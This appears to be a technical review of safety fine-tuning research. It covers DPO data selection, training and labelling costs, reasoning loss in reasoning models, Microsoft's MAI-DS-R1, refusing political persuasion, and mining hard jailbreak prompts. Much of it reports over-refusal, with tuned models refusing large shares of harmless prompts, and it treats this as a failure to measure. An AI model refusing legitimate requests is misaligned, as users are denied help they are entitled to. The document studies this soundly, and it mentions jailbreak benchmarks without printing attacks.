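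When the researchers varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to twelve, variety mattered less than the amount of data. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reached a somewhat different result by selecting 30,000 safety pairs from a pool of 259,000 drawn from five datasets. The selection method compared the model's internal vectors for the preferred and rejected responses and favoured pairs that differed from those already chosen. Training on this 11.6% recovered most of the safety gain from the full pool. Both findings can hold, because pairs on different topics may still teach the model the same thing. The subset is also 15 times as large as 2,000 pairs, so the result supports removing redundant data but does not confirm that 2,000 pairs are enough.

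Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tried replacing part of the safety data with general preference data. Every mixture gave a higher failure rate than safety data alone, so they advise against mixing. But they judged the mixtures by failure rate, and the experiments on LLaMA showed that harmless examples mainly reduce false refusals. Their advice is therefore a poor guide for a model like Llama 70B, which already gave almost no harmful answers but wrongly refused many requests.

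### Why family and size mattered

Before the extra training, the larger model in each family was safer. Afterwards, family affected safety more than size did, and with 1,000 pairs Llama 8B was already safer than Qwen 72B. The researchers found no explanation in the two families' technical reports. Both developers had pretrained their models on more than 15 trillion tokens and used DPO before release.

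The small and large models are hard to compare because their training settings also differed. The large models had a learning rate ten times as high, so each update could change the weights more, but a batch size of 64 instead of 8, so they made one eighth as many updates for the same data. These settings alone cannot explain why Llama 70B started refusing indiscriminately, since Qwen 72B had the same ones and did not. Llama seems to respond more strongly to this kind of training, which helped the small model but harmed the large one.

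Other work has also found weak responses to DPO. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one of them, the model learned to rank the preferred response above the rejected one almost perfectly, but what it wrote did not change. Because the DPO loss measures only relative likelihood, a refusal can become much more likely relative to a harmful answer and still be too unlikely for the model to produce. The paper suggests this happens when the model has a strong tendency to comply and the dataset is small. Developers therefore need to read what the model writes after training rather than rely on the training scores.

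The source of the preferred responses may matter too. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. In one version, the model being trained wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the pair. In the others, GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset supplied the preferred response, and the model being trained supplied the rejected one. The self-written pairs gave the lowest failure rate in every model family, and preferred responses from stronger models gave the worst safety results. Scores on general tasks were about the same across versions.

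Wang and colleagues attribute this to style. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own, and with those pairs the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. The model could lower the loss by learning to prefer one writing style, without learning which requests are harmful. Egida also pairs preferred responses from other models, Mistral or Phi, with rejected ones from the model being trained. The difference in style may help explain Qwen's weak results, but Llama 8B did very well on pairs built the same way, so style cannot be the only cause. Training both models on refusals they wrote themselves would test this explanation directly.

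### The compute arithmetic

A common estimate puts the cost of training at 6 operations per parameter per token. The model needs about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token, and about 4 more to work out how each weight should change. For 8 billion parameters and 1 million tokens:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^6 = 4.8 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations}$$

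At an effective $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, an assumed rate for one modern data-centre GPU, this takes 120 seconds.

DPO takes more compute than SFT on the same number of prompts. Each prompt comes with two responses, which doubles the number of tokens if they are of similar length. The frozen copy of the model also has to process both responses, which adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6. DPO therefore needs $2 \times 8 = 16$ operations per parameter for every 6 that SFT needs, or about 2.7 times as many. A developer can save some of this compute by running the frozen copy once and storing its results.

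Suppose a prompt and one response together have 500 tokens. Then 2,000 pairs contain 2 million tokens, and DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model needs $8 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^6) = 1.28 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which take a little over five minutes. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 47 minutes.

The team's shortest runs, on its smallest datasets, took 7.57 minutes of GPU time for the small models and 1.3 hours for the large ones. The longest took 1.59 and 10.23 hours respectively. That is several times the estimate for 6,410 pairs, but jailbreak prompts can be much longer than 500 tokens, and training runs rarely use a GPU's full capacity.

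The team's prices, $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one, are for these longest runs, at just under $2 per GPU-hour, so training on 2,000 pairs would cost less. The paper gives the 10.23 hours on Qwen 72B's model card as hours of a single GPU. Multiplying them by the 64 GPUs also listed on the card would wrongly give a bill of about $1,300. All 270 training runs together took 44.76 hours, an average of ten minutes each.

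### What the $3 and $20 leave out

The prices cover one successful run each, or about $46 for the four final models. To find out which runs would succeed, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues carried out 270 training runs, 1,048 safety evaluations and 58 evaluations of general performance. These took 1,214 hours, 85% of them for safety evaluation, and the evaluations used more than twice as much electricity as the training. At the same hourly price, the bill would have been about $2,300 if every job had used only one GPU, but it would have been higher in practice because the training runs used between 4 and 64 GPUs. A developer with one model and a known recipe would need far fewer runs, but would still have to test several versions.

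The figures also leave out people's time. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and the paper puts no price on it. Other studies give some idea of what such work costs:

- In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech for $416. At the £9 an hour they earned, this works out at under half a minute per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28.
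- *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.67 for a human preference label from an earlier study that used a commercial annotation service, and reports paying $0.0011 for one from GPT-4o. It also notes that most open datasets come without cost estimates.
- Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per human example. They divided the bill for a large red-teaming project from 2022, at least $60,000, by the number of examples it produced.

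Older studies fall in the same range. In *HRLAIF* (2024), labels from three annotators cost ¥6.3 per pair, a little under a dollar. For *Legend* (2024), people rated how much safer one response was than another, which took about four hours and cost about $40 per person. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports average wages of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour for crowdworkers, who had regular meetings to protect their mental health.

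| Work | Price per item | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech label, GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | $2 |
| Hate speech label, crowdworker | $0.083 | $166 |
| Preference label, annotation service | $0.67 | $1,340 |
| Red-teaming example, 2022 project | $1.30–1.55 | $2,600–3,100 |

There seems to be no public price from 2025 or 2026 for professional red-teaming, or for safety labels from specialists such as doctors or lawyers. Both probably cost more than anything in the table. The crowdworker price is also low for this purpose, because it is for judging short comments, which takes less time than judging long responses to jailbreaks.

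Sorting Egida's 2,949 requests by topic and giving three safety labels to each of 1,000 responses takes 5,949 judgements. At these prices, $0.083 to $0.67 each, the judgements would cost roughly $490 to $4,000, or 11 to 87 times as much as training the four final models. This estimate excludes the time spent reviewing the safe responses.

Language models can do part of this work. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost and found that synthetic data gave good results for $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at about $13,000, and never matched it on summarization. They did not test safety, where a judge's mistakes can have worse consequences. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues think developers cannot automate expanding a safety dataset, because users of different ages, countries and cultures may need different topics.

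Checking the results is harder to automate because someone has to check whether the judge model is right. Ten trial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $30 at the team's price. Paying three people to label 500 responses from one of the resulting models would cost between $125 and $1,005.

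## Safety training and the loss of reasoning ability

Unlike the chat models discussed so far, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers. On a geometry problem, for example, it might try one method, find a contradiction and start again. Some developers produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model in January 2025. Others use distillation, which means SFT on another model's written reasoning.

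In SFT, the written reasoning is part of the target response, so the loss counts its tokens like all the others. If every safety example contains one sentence of reasoning and then a refusal, training makes both short reasoning and refusals more likely. The loss doesn't confine either change to harmful prompts. A model that stops reasoning after one sentence will get most hard mathematics problems wrong, and benchmarks count refusals as wrong answers too.

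### The Safety Tax experiment

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a reasoning model loses through safety training. The main model tested was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked reasoning examples. That training had greatly improved the model's mathematics and science but raised the failure rate from 16.7% to 60.4%.

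The team then trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets, updating all the weights and making five passes through the data. DirectRefusal, which the team built, pairs each harmful request with a refusal and the same thought, "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain, an existing dataset, has long reasoning that varies by request. When a user asks for classified information about FBI investigations, the reasoning covers why someone might ask, the relevant law and the harm disclosure could do.

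In the table, AIME is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
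| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal removed almost all harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on every test than Qwen had before any reasoning training. Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Its ten-point loss on AIME represents only three problems, so the 14 extra errors on GPQA and 21 on MATH500 are better evidence of a real decline. Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, and called it the safety tax.

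The researchers repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy from 55.6% to 40.4% and the failure rate from 50.7% to 6.3%. SafeChain lowered that model's accuracy by only one point but left its failure rate at 42.1%. On LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by eight points without improving safety, as the failure rate went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek-R1 model had written SafeChain's responses, so the researchers suspected that training data does less damage when it resembles the model's own writing.

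The loss may be less general than it looks, because the training data included no ordinary instructions, whereas Bianchi and colleagues had mixed in 20,000. The prompts in DirectRefusal and in the safety test both came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, so the failure rate of 0.8% is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar requests. The paper also doesn't test for false refusals. One of its examples of a harmful question asks for the "f word" in Spanish, which a language learner might reasonably want to know.

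### STAR-1 and policy-based reasoning

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) argued that better data could avoid most of the loss. They collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, with an objective and rules for responding. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each instruction with the relevant policy, and it wrote the reasoning and the answer. GPT-4o scored every example for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

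They trained five reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The safety score is the share of safe responses to four sets of harmful requests, one of which contains jailbreaks. The reasoning score is the average result on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

| R1-distilled model | Safe responses | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2 → 43.0 |
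| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8 → 76.1 |

On average, safety scores rose by 40 points and reasoning scores fell by 1.1, but the changes were larger on some reasoning tests. The 14B model lost 5.5 points on both GPQA and HumanEval, a programming test, while the 32B model gained 7.4 points on HumanEval. The models answered each question only once, and the smallest test had 30 questions, so some of these gains and losses are noise.

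To test whether the written reasoning mattered, the team removed it from the training examples and kept the answers. The 7B model then responded safely to 79.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 93.3% when the reasoning was included, and the 1.5B model to 54.1%, compared with 90.3%. Ordinary chat models, by contrast, were safer when trained on answers alone. The researchers report only safety scores for this comparison, so it supports including reasoning for safety but does not show that doing so preserves ability in mathematics or science.

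Two of the models tuned on STAR-1 refused an average of 31.1% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Adding up to 915 harmless examples modelled on the harmful ones lowered this to 21.9%, but the share of safe responses also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) later found that the tuned 7B model responded safely to every harmful request stated directly, but that 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments of a long text.

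### LoRA and the size of the change

The second reply kept the same data and changed the training method. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained R1-distilled models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had done the most damage. They compared LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible, with updating all the weights.

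Updating all the weights reproduced the safety tax. LoRA made the models about as safe while keeping reasoning close to the original level. The paper plots these results but gives no table of exact scores. It describes slight losses for the 14B model in programming and for the 8B model on AIME, and gains for the 7B model. The safety tests used only direct requests, since the researchers considered jailbreaks outside the scope of this kind of training.

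Xue and Mirzasoleiman think reasoning suffers because full fine-tuning changes the model much more than refusing requires. Earlier research had found that one or a few directions in a model's internal vectors largely control refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning changed the weights of most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Many of those changes were unnecessary for refusing and could interfere with reasoning.

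They worked this out mathematically for a simplified linear model that first learns a base task (standing for reasoning) and then a new one (standing for safety). If LoRA's rank $r$ is at least the rank $r_{\text{new}}$ that the new task needs, the error on the base task satisfies

$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{base}}} + \text{a small term}$$

Here $C$ is a lower bound on full fine-tuning's error on the base task, and $D_{\text{base}}$ measures how many directions in the weights the base ability is spread over. If the new task needs a rank of 1 and the developer chooses 4, the bound allows an error of up to 19% of $C$ when $D_{\text{base}}$ is 15.5, but only 2.5% when it is 118.5. An unnecessarily high rank can therefore do less damage to an ability that depends on many directions.

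The derivation assumes that the two tasks use entirely separate directions, which nobody has shown for reasoning and safety. But it led to the prediction that LoRA should protect simpler abilities less well. As predicted, LoRA did not balance safety and ordinary language tasks well on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. One small model is weak confirmation, but it is a reason not to apply the result to chat models.

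### How far the three studies can be compared

The papers share some models and tests, but no two use the same set-up throughout. *Safety Tax* and STAR-1 are most comparable on GPQA with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where their starting scores differ by one point. Training on DirectRefusal reduced accuracy to 40.4% and training on SafeChain reduced it to 54.5%, while accuracy rose from 56.6% to 61.6% after training on STAR-1. The papers used different safety tests, so these figures cannot show which dataset best balanced safety and reasoning.

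Wang, Tu and colleagues also used a learning rate one fifth as high as Huang and colleagues did, and with 128 examples in each batch, they made only about 40 updates. This gentler training, as well as the reasoning in STAR-1's examples, may help explain why STAR-1 caused only a small loss of reasoning ability.

Measurements of programming ability also conflict. SafeChain reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm this. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the test software caused the discrepancy. It began each answer with an introduction to a Python script, which interrupted the original model's reasoning and lowered its score. The introduction also forced the safety-tuned model to write code, when it would often have refused without it. Some of the measured loss of reasoning is therefore false refusal, which a developer would fix differently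 from a lost ability.

### Tests on the same model in 2026

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these differences by training one model, s1.1-7B, on three datasets with the same settings. Like *Safety Tax*, it updated all the weights and used the higher learning rate. In the third dataset, R1-ACT, every response follows a fixed sequence of understanding the request, assessing its harm and deciding how to answer.

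They also tested Huang and colleagues' suspicion about unfamiliar writing. They had the model being trained rewrite each dataset's reasoning and answers in its own words, and kept the original wherever the rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the task.

| Training data | Reasoning score, original data | Reasoning score, rewritten data | Safe responses, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
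| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% → 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% → 98.4% |

Before safety training, s1.1-7B had a reasoning score of 57.8 and gave safe responses to 38.3% of the harmful requests. DirectRefusal again caused a severe loss in reasoning, and rewriting it recovered about three quarters of that loss. Training on STAR-1 lowered the score by 17 points here, compared with 3 on the R1-distilled 7B model, so the small losses its creators reported do not hold for every model and setting.

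The rewriting probably changed more than style. A reasoning model asked to restate one fixed sentence is likely to produce longer and more varied text, and either change could help. The scores also depend on a limit of 5,000 tokens per response. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the untuned s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, half the score of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size, which suggests that many of its responses reached the limit. The safety scores also call for caution, because after training on R1-ACT the model gave safe responses to 98.4% of the requests in three test sets but harmful responses to 40.0% of the requests in a fourth, BeaverTails.

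In another comparison, *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA for every dataset on Qwen3 reasoning models. Its own method puts an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, collects the model's reasoning and refusal, and then trains the model on these without the instruction. The training data also includes the model's normal answers to harmless prompts. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with harmful answers averaged over three test sets.

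| Training data | Harmful answers | False refusals, XSTest | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.7% | 61.6% | 64.0 |
| SafeChain | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4 |

Training on DirectRefusal with LoRA lowered the reasoning score by less than a point, which is consistent with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results. But the model then refused 61.6% of the safe prompts. In the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning also barely changed, while false refusals rose from 0.8% to 32.0%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure false refusals, so their evidence cannot support the claim in their title that LoRA is all a developer needs.

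### Whether the loss is inherent

Safety training does not inevitably cause large losses in reasoning ability. In the controlled comparisons, LoRA preserved most of the reasoning ability that full fine-tuning on the same data destroyed, and changing the data while keeping the same model and settings raised the reasoning score from 18.5 to 48.7. Neither result would be possible if greater safety itself reduced reasoning ability. For large losses, these results contradict *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance.

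A small, unavoidable loss of reasoning ability is harder to rule out. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from just before safety training, so a model that scores at least as well afterwards has no tax. By that definition, STAR-1's 32B model had none, but most of the other tuned models lost between half a point and three points, and these tests cannot reliably detect changes of about that size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This shows that safety and reasoning ability can coexist, but not what the developers gave up to combine them.

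The severe losses most likely come from repetitive data, training on refusals alone and larger weight changes than the task needs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from SFT on models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and reinforcement learning may have different effects. Developers tuning a reasoning model have good reason to start with LoRA, use reasoning the model wrote itself and include harmless prompts. The tests should cover false refusals and mathematics, as well as instruction-following, which declined in some of the automated tuning described later.

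### Microsoft's retuning of DeepSeek-R1

In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a retuned version of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Much of the work aimed to make the model answer more questions, since R1 avoided many on subjects such as Chinese governance and historical events. Microsoft's model card, *MAI DS R1*, gives the two objectives as reducing restrictions aligned with the Chinese Communist Party and improving protection against harmful requests.

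In the announcement, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describe about 350,000 examples on blocked topics, which they made by turning keywords into questions and translating them into several languages. Another 110,000 examples, on safety, came from the public training data of Tülu 3. The examples on blocked topics, about three quarters of the total, taught the model to answer.

All the results below are Microsoft's own claims.

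| Target | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked topics | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages | Answered 99.3%, or 2.2 times R1's share |
| Harmful content | 320 requests from HarmBench | Attack success rate less than half of R1's |
| Reasoning and knowledge | Public benchmarks | On par with R1 |

An internal Microsoft model also graded how well the answers on blocked topics addressed the question. None of the three tests covers harmless requests that look dangerous, so the false refusal rate outside the blocked topics is unknown. The announcement does show the new model refusing to print the lyrics of "Piano Man", which the original R1 had supplied, and to explain how to steal particular cars.

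If the claim about reasoning is right, it fits the research on self-written data. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* entry in the Azure model catalogue, DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets of prompts. But Microsoft did not publish a comparison with other training data, and the large share of ordinary answers could equally have protected reasoning.

The release was a single correction with no plan for updates. In its summary of the training data, Microsoft (2025) gives March 2025 as the last date of collection and reports no collection after deployment. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers reach models from many hosts. Its *MAI DS R1* page shows that no provider there has served the model since 12 December 2025, about eight months after its release. Anyone who still wants to use the model has to find another host or download the weights and run all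 671 billion parameters themselves.

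## Teaching Qwen3-8B to refuse one topic

Microsoft retuned DeepSeek-R1 to answer political questions that the original model avoided. Other organisations want a model to refuse requests about one part of the same subject. A public-sector assistant, for example, might need to explain how an election works but decline to write campaign propaganda. General safety tools don't make this distinction. The judge model Llama Guard 3 covers elections only when a text contains false information about how the electoral system works, and it has no category for propaganda.

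In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) at the company Multiverse Computing trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for persuasion, propaganda, targeted manipulation or incitement, but to answer factual, historical and explanatory questions about the same events. They treat where to draw the line as a choice for whoever deploys the model. Some of the requests to be refused are ordinary political speech. For example, the model should refuse to argue that the Australian Border Force deserves condemnation for enforcing a refugee policy in 2020, but should answer the paired harmless question about what role the Border Force played in that policy.

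### Missing refusals

The team generated about 40,000 harmful prompts in stages, starting with subtopics, then specific aims, then requests in the voice of one of 38 personas, most of them politically radical. Following the ThinkSafe recipe, it then instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse the prompts in its own words and checked the refusals with a classifier called WildGuard.

With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 prompts, or 19.88%. A developer who drops these prompts may lose the most useful examples, because some are requests that the model answers even when told not to. The researchers tried two repairs. Escalate retries for up to four rounds with stronger instructions, which left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. Graft attaches a general refusal borrowed from another prompt.

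The repairs completed the dataset, but the paper doesn't claim that they produced a better model. Graft may even have increased false refusals. When the harmless training examples came from SafeChain, the model trained on grafted refusals refused 25.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on single-attempt refusals. Generic rationales had also increased false refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. But the difference between the two Qwen models disappeared when Qwen wrote the harmless answers itself (4.4% against 5.2%).

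### The combined loss

For harmful prompts, the training uses cross-entropy, the ordinary SFT loss, with the refusal as the target. For harmless prompts, it uses a forward KL term. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the next-token predictions of the model in training, $P_\theta$, with those of a frozen copy of the original, $P_0$. The paper describes the combination in words, as a weighting by the number of tokens of each kind. Written as a weighted average, the loss is

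$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_h + N_b}\left[-\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) + \sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} \sum_{v} P_0(v \mid c_t) \log \frac{P_0(v \mid c_t)}{P_\theta(v \mid c_t)}\right]$$

$N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of tokens from harmful and harmless examples, $c_t$ is the text before token $t$, and $v$ runs over every token the model could write next.

Suppose that, given a civics question, the frozen model begins an answer with a probability of 0.98 and a refusal with a probability of 0.02. If training on refusals raises the probability of a refusal to 0.1, the KL penalty at that position is 0.05. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.60, and at 0.9 it is 2.16. The penalty is zero when training begins because the trained and frozen models are identical. Once the refusal examples change the predictions on harmless prompts, the penalty pulls those predictions back toward the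 frozen model's.

The KL term uses the text of a harmless example only to set the positions at which training compares the fine-tuned model with the original, not as an answer to copy. The source of the text matters, possibly because Qwen is likely to reach the positions in its own text again but may not reach those in another model's. The term also discourages changes that would correct the original model's faults, such as wrongly refusing a harmless prompt. That was a small problem here, because the original Qwen3-8B refused only 2% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

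LoRA lets the developer make the comparison without keeping a second copy of the model in memory, because switching off the added weights gives the frozen model's predictions.

López-Ávila and colleagues varied the data but kept the same loss, so the most direct evidence for the KL term comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested it on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. When they replaced the usual loss on harmless responses with forward KL, the average of three harmful-answer rates and the false refusal rate fell from 29.7% to 26.4%, and the reasoning score rose from 44.0 to 45.5. The run, including data generation, took 3.45 hours instead of 3.05.

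Research on forgetting suggests that the choice of data for the penalty matters. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model forgets more the further it moves from the base model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. But penalising that movement directly does not reliably reduce forgetting. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions with a KL penalty on the same questions. A weak penalty hardly reduced forgetting, and a stronger one could stop the model from learning the new task and still not restore its old abilities. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports better results from combining a KL penalty with data that stands in for the model's earlier training data. One setting reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without hurting performance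 on the new task. The political training resembles this second approach because it penalises changes on harmless prompts but not on harmful ones.

*Towards Continual Learning* also used reverse KL, which swaps $P_\theta$ and $P_0$. Forward KL mainly penalises the model for making the frozen model's likely responses unlikely, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving responses the frozen model would rarely give. Forward KL should therefore be better at preserving a range of earlier responses, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that this intuition can wrongly predict which training methods cause less forgetting.

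### Refusal spreads beyond politics

Before training, Qwen3-8B refused 9.47% of the persuasion requests. After four passes through the refusals from Escalate, with no harmless examples, it refused 84.75%. On three general sets of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although all the training prompts were about politics. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest. This is an extreme case of refusals spreading to harmless prompts, which *Refuse without Refusal* traced to cues that harmful and harmless prompts share.

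The table shows what happened when the team added harmless examples. Each row for a trained model averages two runs, each with twelve passes through the data. The middle columns come from 1,539 held-out pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair are about the same event, but the model should refuse one and answer the other.

| Training data | Persuasion requests refused | Harmful half of pairs refused | Harmless half of pairs refused | Unsafe answers, general tests | XSTest false refusals |
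|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | – | – | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 95.6% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals + Qwen's own harmless answers | 76.0% | 89.8% | 31.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| Refusals + SafeChain answers + harmless halves of pairs | 74.8% | 87.4% | 1.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

The rows don't isolate the effect of the harmless data, because the refusals-only model also used Escalate, while the other two used single-attempt refusals. The change in the general tests is still large enough to interpret. Once the model answered most harmless prompts again, its rate of unsafe answers rose back to about three quarters of the original, so most of the apparent gain in general safety had come from indiscriminate refusal.

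A deployer who wants general safety therefore also needs to train on general harmful prompts. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on such prompts, it gave unsafe answers to an average of 5.6% of requests in these three sets and refused 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

The researchers used WildGuard both to select the training refusals and to count refusals in the tests, which raises the same doubt as Llama Guard's double role in the Egida experiments. They inspected samples of the output themselves but had no independent human raters.

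### Three kinds of harmless data

The first remedy was to add general compliant answers. For nearly the same 5,000 SafeChain prompts, the team compared SafeChain's answers with answers that Qwen wrote and WildGuard verified. After four passes with single-attempt refusals, the false refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% with SafeChain's answers and 5.2% with Qwen's. Unsafe answers increased modestly. The two sets of answers differed in both source and checking, so the effects of each cannot be separated.

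The second remedy was FakeHarm, a set of 11,955 prompts that only look harmful. Some are about shooting in a competitive game, morphine in academic chemistry, or "targeted killing" as a subject for a paper on international relations. The team removed prompts that WildGuard classified as harmful and those for which Qwen didn't give a compliant answer. Adding FakeHarm to the refusals sharply reduced false refusals on XSTest and worked better than adding SafeChain's answers. According to the paper's text, unsafe answers fell as well, but the caption of the corresponding graph describes a rise from near zero. A rise is more plausible because models trained only on refusals already gave almost no unsafe answers.

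XSTest is also a favourable test for FakeHarm, whose 18 types of prompt include all five that Bianchi and colleagues took from XSTest. A lower false refusal rate on XSTest therefore partly reflects training on the same kinds of prompt.

The third remedy used matched pairs. For each harmful training prompt, a generator wrote two new prompts about the same event or institution, a harmful one asking for persuasion and a harmless one asking for information. The ablation added 4,986 of the harmless prompts to the training data. After four passes, refusals of harmless prompts in the held-out pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that the model refused, fell from 0.92 to 0.88. Across the 1,539 test pairs, the model answered about 443 more requests for information and 64 more for persuasion.

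Recall differed by up to 3.1 points between repeated training runs with different random seeds, so a single drop of 4.2 points could be partly noise. The drop is probably real, because recall also fell in two other comparisons, by 2.9 points in Qwen and 4.4 points in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the distilled model, refusals on the harmless half fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, a large improvement, but the model still refused more than a quarter of legitimate borderline questions.

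Matched pairs did not reduce false refusals on XSTest, where Qwen's rate stayed at 13.2% in the same comparison. General compliant answers had the opposite weakness. When these were Qwen's own answers, the model refused only 3% of the safe prompts in XSTest but 31% of the legitimate political questions in the pairs, so a developer who relied on XSTest would have thought the problem almost solved.

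Using WildGuard to check the answers in the paired data did not significantly improve the results further. This is consistent with the loss, because its KL term doesn't use those answers as targets. Developers who train on harmless answers with ordinary SFT have more reason to check them.

### Training on a model's own failures

López-Ávila's team had to invent its harmful prompts. A developer can also search existing prompts for ones the model fails on, as Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, and generated 64 responses to each prompt with each of two Llama chat models. Three judge models voted on each response.

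A prompt was usable if some responses were harmful and others were not. The harmful ones showed that the model had something to learn, and a randomly chosen safe one became the training target. For Llama 3 8B, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful response and five always did, which left 2,388 usable prompts. The researchers trained the model on the half that most often produced harmful responses. For comparison, they also trained it on a random half.

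In a second version, they alternated harmful prompts with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks, such as a long role-play with an innocent request. The targets for the harmless prompts were the model's own compliant responses. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in that order.

| Training data | WildJailbreak failure rate | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
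|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% / 0.9% | 78.6% / 91.4% | 35.7% / 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
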